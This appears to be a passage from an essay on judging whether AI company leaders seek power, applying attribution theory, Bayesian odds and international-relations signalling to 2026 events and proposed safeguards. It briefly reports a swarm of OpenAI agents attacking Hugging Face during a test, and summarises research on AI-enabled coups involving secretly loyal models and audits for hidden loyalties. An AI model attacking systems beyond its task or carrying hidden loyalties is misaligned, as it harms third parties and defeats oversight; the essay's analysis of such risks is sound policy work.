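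Leslie McArthur tested this scheme in "The How and What of Why" (1972) by giving students one-sentence events along with the three kinds of information. The students used all three, but what other people did affected their answers least. This is a problem when people judge AI leaders, because what rival leaders do is often the easiest of the three to find out.

Kelley's discounting principle, from "Attribution in Social Interaction" (1971), helps when an observer has seen an act only once. It gives any one cause less weight when other plausible causes are present. Pressure from investors and rivals could also cause racing, so racing is weak evidence of a power motive. Under Kelley's augmentation principle, the observer should give more weight to whatever drove an act if the person faced pressure not to do it. Anthropic lost government business because Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms,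 so his reason for refusing was probably strong.

In an earlier experiment by Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen (1961), people reasoned this way. Students heard a recorded interview with a man applying to be either a submariner, a job said to require a sociable person, or an astronaut, a job said to require someone happy alone. When he seemed to suit the job, the students drew only cautious conclusions about him. When he seemed to be the opposite of what it required, they were much more confident that they knew what he was really like.

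### How far one act should change an opinion

Discounting gives the direction in which an opinion should move. Bayes' rule gives the distance. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the act = odds before the act × (probability of the act with the motive ÷ probability of the act without it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a hypothetical leader has a 20 per cent chance of having a power motive, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then races her rivals. Nearly everyone in her post does, so we assume the probability of racing is 0.95 with the motive and 0.85 without it. The ratio is 1.12, which raises the odds to 0.28 and the chance that she has the motive to only about 22 per cent.

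Now suppose she refuses a limit that would bind every rival equally, and the probability of refusing is 0.60 if she has the motive and 0.15 if she doesn't. Refusal is then four times as likely with the motive, so this act alone would raise the odds that she has it from 0.25 to 1, and the probability from 20 to 50 per cent.

Refusing a rule that slows everyone down is informative, because a leader who races only for fear of falling behind would lose no ground under it. In Gan's model she even gains, since each lab keeps the same chance of the prize and the risk of catastrophe falls. A leader who wants to come out on top, or who can't bear to have anyone above her, still has something to lose.

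All these probabilities are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on one of them, the chance that a leader without the motive would refuse.

| Act | Probability with the motive | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a power motive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 22% |
| Refusing the common limit | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 50% |
| Refusing, if leaders without the motive often distrust the enforcer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 27% |
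| Refusing, if leaders without the motive hardly ever refuse | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| Accepting the common limit | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 11% |

The observer's starting opinion matters too. The same refusal would move one observer from 5 per cent to 17 per cent and another from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. They could agree about everything the leader had done and still disagree about her motives.

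An observer can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the leader raises money ten times, and the observer treats each round as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.12. His estimate would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. But if the leader was raising money for the same bills each time, the last nine rounds add almost no evidence.

### When precautions look like threats

Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem in states, which also have to guess whether a rival is ambitious or afraid. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis explained that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a state that fears its neighbour might buy tanks. Tanks can attack as well as defend, so the neighbour can't tell that they were bought out of fear, and it buys some too. The first state takes this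 as proof that it was right to worry. Both states now have more tanks but are no safer, even though neither wanted the other's land.

Jervis thought that how severe the dilemma was depended on whether attacking was easier than defending, and on whether others could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can build fortresses without alarming its neighbours, because fortresses can't be used to invade them. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the two kinds of weapon look the same.

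Frontier AI seems close to this worst case. A company that wants to study the dangers of advanced models needs much the same chips and engineers as one that wants to dominate the market, and a lead of a few months might be decisive. Published safety research is perhaps the closest equivalent to a fortress, because it protects the company that produces it and poses little threat to rivals.

### Gestures that a greedy state would not make

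Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) distinguishes security seekers, which want only to protect what they have, from greedy states, which want to expand even when they are safe. A security seeker would like to prove that it is one, but it can't do this just by saying so, because a greedy state would say the same.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd worked out when a gesture can show whether a state is greedy or only seeks security. Suppose either kind of state would gain 4 by convincing a rival of its good intentions. By scrapping some old tanks, a security seeker would lose 0.5 and a greedy state 1. The greedy state would accept that loss to be believed, so the rival has no reason to believe either of them. If a security seeker pulled back the forces needed for an invasion, it would lose 2 in protection. A greedy state would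 lose 7, because it would also give up a chance of conquest worth 5. Only the security seeker would make this gesture, so the rival can tell the two apart. Disbanding the whole army would mean a loss of 9 for the security seeker and 14 for the greedy state, so neither would do it.

A costly signal therefore has to involve a sacrifice large enough to deter the greedy but small enough for others to accept. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men without waiting for the West, and would withdraw tank divisions and assault units from Eastern Europe. The next year he let the region's communist governments fall. These steps would have been a major setback for a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe. The troop cut that Dulles dismissed in 1956 was a weaker signal, because the Soviet Union kept control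 of Eastern Europe and was building up its nuclear weapons.

Failing to make such a gesture does not prove greed. Glaser pointed out that a security seeker may think it too dangerous to reduce its defenses when the rival might be greedy. The same goes for an AI company that will not pause alone, because in Gan's model it would lose nearly all its chance of winning the prize. A rule that applies to every company greatly reduces what a leader loses by slowing down if she only fears her rivals, but not if she wants to beat them.

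### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 several AI leaders asked for limits on their own industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Three days earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap. The same week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

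*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test. Amodei proposed three steps, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours.

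Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, noted that the limits Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry and not on Anthropic acting alone. We would expect this of a leader who faces the pressures Gan describes. But Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so a leader who cared only about commercial advantage could also have supported it.

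### Sincere warning or bid for protection?

Supporters believe the calls are sincere. Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts with no company to protect are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

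These are, in effect, two of Kelley's comparisons. People outside the job share the worry, so someone can have it without holding the job. Running a technology company also doesn't reliably lead people to give such warnings. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called them overhyped two years later, though both had large AI businesses to promote.

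Alexander's point about consistency fits some leaders better than others. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, he was already comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-creature, who takes a whole day to say hello. Altman has been less consistent. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct, and his essay on the "Intelligence Age" a year later did not mention extinction. By September 2026 he was again acknowledging that AI might escape human control. He may have been following the evidence or adjusting the warning to his company's needs.

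The opposing reading is regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define as an industry co-opting regulation to serve private over public welfare. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the classic example of the American airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carrier (a major national airline) in 40 years. The Patriot Post's copy of the column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), accuses the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel". The suspicion is reasonable on its face, because an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly could look the same whether they meant to protect the public or their market shares.

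David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Carney (2026), in the Washington Examiner article *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too mild and argues that big business does not need to capture rules that it created. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

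The economist Alex Tabarrok disagreed with the capture reading in "What regulatory capture actually looks like". Cowen, who shares a blog with him, agreed that the standard model of capture does not apply, but preferred to explain the calls by the leaders' distrust of one another. Amodei's requests give Tabarrok's position some support. An established company seeking protection would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei opposes broad federal override and any weakening of liability. This counts against the capture reading but does not refute it, because a rich company can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one.

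Accusations of capture can also be strategic. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an online essay, describes how industry interests allege capture to defeat regulation they dislike. So an observer can't settle the matter by asking which side complains about corporate power.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks it hardly matters. He argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of others. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In Karpf's view, a concern that always gives way to commercial ambition does not make someone a safe choice to write the rules.

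### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about some of the leaders' decisions and the same prediction about others.

| Decision | Power motive | Competition and investors | Conviction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | High | High | High while distrusted rivals keep building | High |
| Limit that binds every rival | Praise in general, resistance when it bites | Acceptance if it really binds rivals | Acceptance if the enforcer seems trustworthy | No general limit on pace to accept or refuse |
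| Outside evaluators | Access that the company can withdraw | Access once rivals or the law require it | Early access, even alone | Anthropic went first; their independence is in dispute |
| Personal control | Kept, even at a high price | Kept where it helps the company compete | Kept until a trusted body can take over | Untouched by Amodei's three steps |

Compute spending can't separate the explanations, for the same reasons that it was poor evidence for Cowen's view. The test in the second row is more promising, but nobody has run it yet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September because, he said, China would not pause. Leaders who praised a common limit were therefore unlikely to have to obey one soon. Suppose a leader with a power motive would praise such a limit 60 per cent of the time, and a leader without one would do so 75 per cent of the time. Praise would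 then lower the chance that a leader has a power motive only from 20 to 17 per cent.

Lobbying on actual bills is better evidence, since a bill might pass. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, who said that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, OpenAI has resisted rules that would bind its competitors too. That fits a power motive better than praise for pacing does, but it is still weaker evidence than the invented refusal. A company may think a particular bill is badly written or want one national rule, and its lobbyists' conduct is only indirect evidence of what Altman wants. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious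 incidents publicly.

In September, Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluation in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company had begun working with the evaluators by the end of November. Amodei wants the law to require the same of every frontier company. A leader who had something to hide, or who hated supervision, would have good reason not to let outsiders examine how the company trains its models.

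How much Anthropic gives up by letting evaluators in depends on what they can do with their findings. Karpf notes that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have the government's backing. He expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of an Anthropic salary will either apply for jobs there or be outmatched. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluator Amodei named. If so, an ambitious leader could make the gesture and lose little, much as a greedy state could scrap old tanks. The evaluators' first damaging report will be more revealing, because Anthropic will then have to choose whether to let them publish it and stay.

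Anthropic also accepted two small delays, whose effects Lifland (2026) tried to estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. One is an experimental 14-day wait before a new model may help develop the next. Lifland's modeling suggests that keeping this wait throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The other is a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model. He thinks this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect.

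These sacrifices may be too small to reveal a leader's motive. If Gan's assumption about the value of a head start is right, falling four weeks behind would cut a lab's odds against a rival by about 7 per cent. That matters to a company in a close race, but a leader who wanted power might well accept it to gain the goodwill of regulators and recruits. Lifland calls the 14-day wait non-negligible, but would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China.

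OpenAI's restraint is hard to interpret for a different reason. Axios reports that it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. The pause presumably delayed its work, but a company whose agents have just attacked another company has plenty of reasons to pause, whoever runs it. By Kelley's discounting principle, that makes the pause weaker evidence of its leaders' personal motives.

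Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Supporters and critics each tend to cite only one kind of case, but anyone judging Amodei's motive should count both.

A power motive should show most clearly in how leaders treat their own control, which the calls to slow down barely address. Amodei's three steps would leave every chief executive with the same votes as before. Anthropic's founders kept their special share after the company listed. But Anthropic had already let a trust elect most of its directors, and a founder who wanted power above all would have been unlikely to propose that.

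### Why a clear test is rare

Once observers treat an act as a sign of good faith, leaders have a reason to perform it whatever their motives. Amodei says he encourages something like this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may make the industry safer, but the second and third companies to adopt the practice may only be competing for staff, so an observer learns less about their leaders than about the first company's. A White House accord has since recommended steps similar to Anthropic's for the whole industry, so leaders' motives for bringing in evaluators will now be even harder to judge.

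There are also few cases, since about half a dozen people run the leading laboratories and each has faced only a handful of decisions like these. They also watch one another closely and copy each other. A consensus comparison among so few people is therefore much weaker than one among hundreds who decide independently.

Timing could help a little. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. By 2026 he wanted to slow down, and according to Karpf, Anthropic was winning at that point. Someone who wanted to protect his company's lead would have changed his mind at the same time. If Anthropic fell well behind and Amodei still wanted a limit that would make catching up harder, self-interest would look like a weaker explanation.

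Conviction is the hardest explanation to separate from ambition. In the invented example, the leaders without a power motive included both those driven by competition and those driven by conviction. Suppose the starting chances are 20 per cent for a power motive, 30 for conviction and 50 for competition. Suppose also that a leader driven by conviction refuses the common limit 35 per cent of the time, because she distrusts whoever would enforce it, while one driven by competition refuses 3 per cent of the time. The average refusal rate for leaders without a power motive is then the 0.15 used before. After a refusal, the chance that competition explains the leader's conduct falls from 50 to 6 per cent. The chance of a power motive rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but the chance of conviction also rises, from 30 to 44 per cent.

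The refusal has nearly ruled out the job as the explanation and left the other two almost equally likely. It would be easier to tell them apart if we could see how she responded when a body she trusted offered to take over, but no public body can yet make that offer to the head of an AI company.

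## How the explanation changes which safeguards work

Boards, voters and legislators usually have to choose safeguards before anyone knows why a leader seeks power. They can try to pick better leaders or give whoever holds the post reasons to behave well. James Fearon examined how these aims interact in "Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians" (1999). Voters can use an election to choose a good type of politician, or to punish a bad record so that future incumbents will behave.

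Fearon showed that using elections to select good leaders tends to make it harder to use them to punish bad performance. If all politicians were alike, voters would lose nothing by dismissing one who had performed badly, so they could credibly threaten to do it. Once candidates differ even slightly, voters do better to back whoever seems likely to govern well next. Incumbents know this, so the threat of dismissal deters them less.

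*Principled Agents?* (2006), by the economist Timothy Besley, examines the reverse problem, that good incentives can hide bad leaders. In a simple version of his model, politicians serve at most two terms. Suppose 60 per cent of them are good and always behave well. If the bad ones misbehave from the start, 60 per cent of leaders behave well in the first term. Voters then replace the bad ones from the same pool, so 84 per cent behave well in the second (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). But if fear of losing makes every bad politician behave at first, all leaders behave well in the first term and only 60 per cent do in the second, because voters can't tell whom to remove and bad politicians in their last term have no election to fear.

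When both terms matter equally, the fear of losing does more good than harm. When the second term matters more than about 1.7 times as much as the first, voters would be better off if bad leaders revealed themselves early. That condition may well hold for AI, since a laboratory's power could grow enormously within a few years. A chief executive who behaves well while she needs her board may stop behaving well when she no longer needs it.

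Both methods seem to work to some extent on American governors. In "Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections" (2011), James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose compared governors who could run again with equally experienced ones whom a term limit prevented from running. Economic growth was higher, and taxes and borrowing costs were lower, under those who could run again. Re-elected governors also did better than first-term governors with the same eligibility to run again, either because voters had voted out the worst or because experience helped. These results only measure economic management, though, and a governor can manage an economy well while gathering too much power.

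### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a leader's character is the problem, a board should vet candidates, keep the power to dismiss whoever it appoints, and avoid giving any one person decisive control. The formal power to dismiss a leader may not be enough without a successor whom staff and investors will accept, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

Replacing the leader achieves much less if competition is the problem, because the successor faces the same rivals. The remedy is a rule that applies to every lab, since a lab that slows down alone gets only about a quarter of the benefit in Gan's model. The rule also needs verification because, as Gan points out, a lab can still improve its odds of winning by secretly speeding up when every lab is supposed to slow equally.

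When the office drives a leader's conduct, reformers have to change the office. Divided powers stop a president from taking more control to meet every public expectation, and fixed terms limit how long any president can try. Offering rulers a safe exit helps when they have good reason to fear what will happen after they leave, as many have had. But an amnesty protects the guilty and may lead the next ruler to expect one. A safe exit would also help less at AI companies, because their founders can usually leave with their shares and their freedom.

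Conviction is harder to guard against. A leader who sincerely believes only she can be trusted would pass a test of sincerity. Bonuses for caution may not move her either, if she thinks slowing down would let someone reckless take control of the future. So someone who does not share her belief has to be able to stop her.

Such a veto is useful even if leaders aren't unusually biased. In "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose five laboratories could release the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of honestly misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. If one outside body with the same error rate must also approve,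 the chance falls to about 4 per cent. This assumes that the body's errors are independent of the laboratories' errors. If it relies on their tests and shares their assumptions, it adds little protection.

### Choosing when the cause is uncertain

An invented example shows how sure we would need to be about the cause. Suppose that personal safeguards, such as vetting and limits on one person's control, prevent 80 per cent of the harm if the cause is personal but only 10 per cent if it is situational. A common rule prevents 20 per cent of the harm from a personal cause and 70 per cent from a situational one. Let p be the chance that the cause is personal. If the harm would be equally large either way, the two options are equally good when:

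0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p)

This gives a break-even point of p = 50 per cent, above which personal safeguards are the better choice. If a personal cause would do five times as much harm, perhaps because a leader who loves power would never give it up, we multiply 0.8p and 0.2p by five, and the break-even point falls to about 17 per cent. Someone who thinks a hurried race could kill everyone might instead expect a situational cause to do more harm. If it did five times as much, the break-even point would rise to 83 per cent.

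The last two columns of the table assume a 20 per cent chance of a personal cause. The last row assumes that each safeguard stops its usual share of whatever harm the other misses.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented if the cause is personal | Harm prevented if it is situational | Average, equal harms | Average, personal harm five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal safeguards | 80% | 10% | 24% | 49% |
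| Common rule | 20% | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Both | 84% | 73% | 75% | 79% |

Using both safeguards is much better than using either alone, so the break-even point between them matters only when a legislature or board has the time, money or political support for only one.

Evidence about motive is worth collecting when it could change the choice of safeguard. The hypothetical leader initially had a 20 per cent chance of having a power motive. Learning that she raced her rivals raised it to 22 per cent, which would not change the choice under either assumption about harm. Learning that she accepted a common limit lowered it to 11 per cent. If personal harm is five times as large, that is below the 17 per cent threshold, so the common rule becomes the better choice.

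Conviction doesn't fit neatly under either personal ambition or situational pressure. Vetting would miss a leader who sincerely believes in her cause, but a limit on how many votes she can hold would still restrain her. Safeguards that restrict the post are therefore more dependable than those that require someone to judge the leader's motives.

### Rules written for knaves

David Hume thought that people who design a government should not rely on judging anyone's motives. In "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741), he wrote that when they plan its checks, every man "ought to be supposed a knave". He didn't believe most men were knaves, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. One reason he gave for the maxim was that people behave worse for a party than for themselves, because their own side approves of whatever helps it, so they stop feeling ashamed.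 The same could happen in a company whose staff believe the world depends on its winning.

James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), wanted to use selfish motives. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Each branch of government would have the power to resist the others, and its members would want to protect that power. But he still argued, in No. 57, that a constitution should first find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous.

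A rule designed this way makes the leader's motive matter less. If OpenAI's founders had agreed at the start that nobody could appoint a majority of the board, they would not have needed to decide in 2017 whether Musk wanted control for its own sake. But the right choice of rule still depends on what causes the conduct. Directors who share power equally can still vote unanimously to speed up because a rival has.

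### What distrust can cost

In "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues" (1997), the economist Bruno Frey objected to Hume's approach, arguing that people who would have behaved well out of duty may stop if the rules treat them as cheats. Samuel Bowles, another economist, gathered much of the evidence for this in *The Moral Economy* (2016).

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the idea in "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006). One participant had 120 points and could give some to a partner, who received double the amount given. The partner first chose whether to require at least 10 points or set no minimum. Participants gave 23 points on average when there was no minimum and 17.5 when there was one. The minimum forced selfish participants to give something, but it made many others less generous.

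The effect may be smaller than this suggests. In "Hidden Costs of Control" (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They mostly found that control made people less generous, but usually not by enough to leave the partner who imposed it clearly worse off.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters set the minimum. People gave more in this version than when their partner had chosen to impose the same limit, so they seem to have resented the distrust more than the limit. That favours general rules adopted in advance, such as a law that puts evaluators in every laboratory, over measures aimed at one suspected person, such as a particular chief executive.

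The weight of the objection depends on what the safeguard is for. Regulators rely on goodwill when they want engineers to volunteer reports of near misses, and heavy-handed rules could stop those reports. But if one leader used a very powerful AI system to take over a country, goodwill among the others would not make up for it. Hume's approach seems worth some lost goodwill when the danger is that large.

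### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and, for OpenAI, Brockman. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

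Amodei and Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

If competition drives the conduct, the accord is a weak remedy, because it sets no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking it. Gan used his model to estimate how much audits could achieve by making labs take more care. If every lab raised its spending on safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs in the model offset part of the extra safety by racing harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power. That would leave nothing for customers, which no real company could sustain, so the 54 per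 cent is a rough guide at best. With a common rule on speed as well as the extra safety research, the model puts the probability at 4 per cent.

The board committee is the safeguard most relevant to a leader's character, but its independence depends on who chooses the directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors there can hardly keep their seats against his wishes. The accord is also a poor check on a leader who acts from conviction, because the outside auditors can report that the controls have failed but cannot stop the company.

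### Amodei's proposals and the leaked bill

Two months later Amodei proposed turning much of this into law and adding what the accord had left out. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the details. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Every frontier company would give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also slow the use of AI to improve AI and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

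Amodei suggested slowing self-improvement with a waiting period before a much stronger model may help develop its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days, four to six times the wait Anthropic has adopted by itself. That difference makes sense if competition keeps a company from waiting longer on its own. Amodei argued that even if most companies behaved safely, one that didn't could endanger the public.

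Amodei also proposes an outside veto, which would let the government block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public were unacceptable. This would restrain a sincere leader as well as an ambitious one. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. That is a reasonable precaution, given that the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The veto would also give a president more power over the industry, so courts or a legislature would need to check it.

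A confidential bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices earlier in the autumn contained a much weaker veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An official who strongly suspected a danger but could not show that it was imminent might have had to let the release go ahead. The labs could also have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, though an evaluator who hoped to be hired again could still have felt some pressure.

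Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company may circulate less than its ideal bill, but thought this draft unacceptable even as a compromise. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

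Congress may not pass any version soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Permission to cooperate

Without a law to set the pace, the companies would have to agree on one themselves, and antitrust law generally works against competitors who agree to hold back their products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter even harmless cooperation. Its examples of useful cooperation include testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause is legally the most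 awkward of these because it restricts output.

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

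American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt other companies, but they do not protect a private deal to slow down. The leaders' legal protection may therefore depend on whether they were asking for a law or making promises to one another.

Antitrust relief is useful if leaders want to slow down and only fear of their rivals or a lawsuit stops them. If some of them want to dominate the market, meetings to coordinate a slowdown would also give them a chance to divide it up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for relief "a ruse". Gan would distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the difficulty,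 because companies would not have to agree on a pace among themselves.

### Safeguards against a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered the most extreme form of power-seeking in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone seizing a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. Advanced AI could do their work instead. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty built in during training, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models.

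They recommend that developers and governments adopt rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and enforce them with tight security and audits that look for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent institutions to have access to powerful AI so that they can check one another, much as Madison wanted ambition to check ambition. These aims partly conflict, since tight security limits how many people have access to the models.

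These measures are best suited to restraining leaders who are motivated by power, but they would also work against leaders who act from conviction. A model that refuses to help overthrow a government would refuse a sincere leader as well as a cynical one, unless whoever controls its training can remove the refusal. That risk is a good reason for outside evaluators to examine how companies train their models, as Amodei proposes. The measures do little to stop companies from racing, because a company could follow all of them and still develop its models as fast as it can.

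Davidson and his co-authors also argue that leaders who don't yet know which of them will end up ahead all have reason to support protections against a coup, since any of them could be the victim. Once one leader is clearly winning, that leader has less reason to support them.

### Who gains from a common rule

A rule that binds every company may still favour the ones that are already big. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in late 2026. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want regulation only to cement their position and keep out new competitors.

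Compliance costs are one way this could happen. A programme of tests and audits costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter pace, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. Legislators can largely solve this problem by exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier.

If a limit on pace makes every frontier lab advance at the same speed, a lab that is six months behind when the limit starts will still be six months behind when it ends, and exemptions don't solve this problem. A temporary ceiling on capability would let trailing labs catch up, but more labs would be level when the ceiling rose, and they might race harder.

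How bad this is depends on why leaders seek power. In Gan's model two labs race less dangerously than three, so if competition is the main cause, a rule that kept out newcomers could make the race somewhat safer. If one of the protected leaders has a power motive, the same rule removes rivals who might have kept that leader in check. A legislature that doesn't know which is true could set the limit on the companies to expire after a fixed period unless a later vote renews it. By then voters and legislators would know which companies had gained from it.
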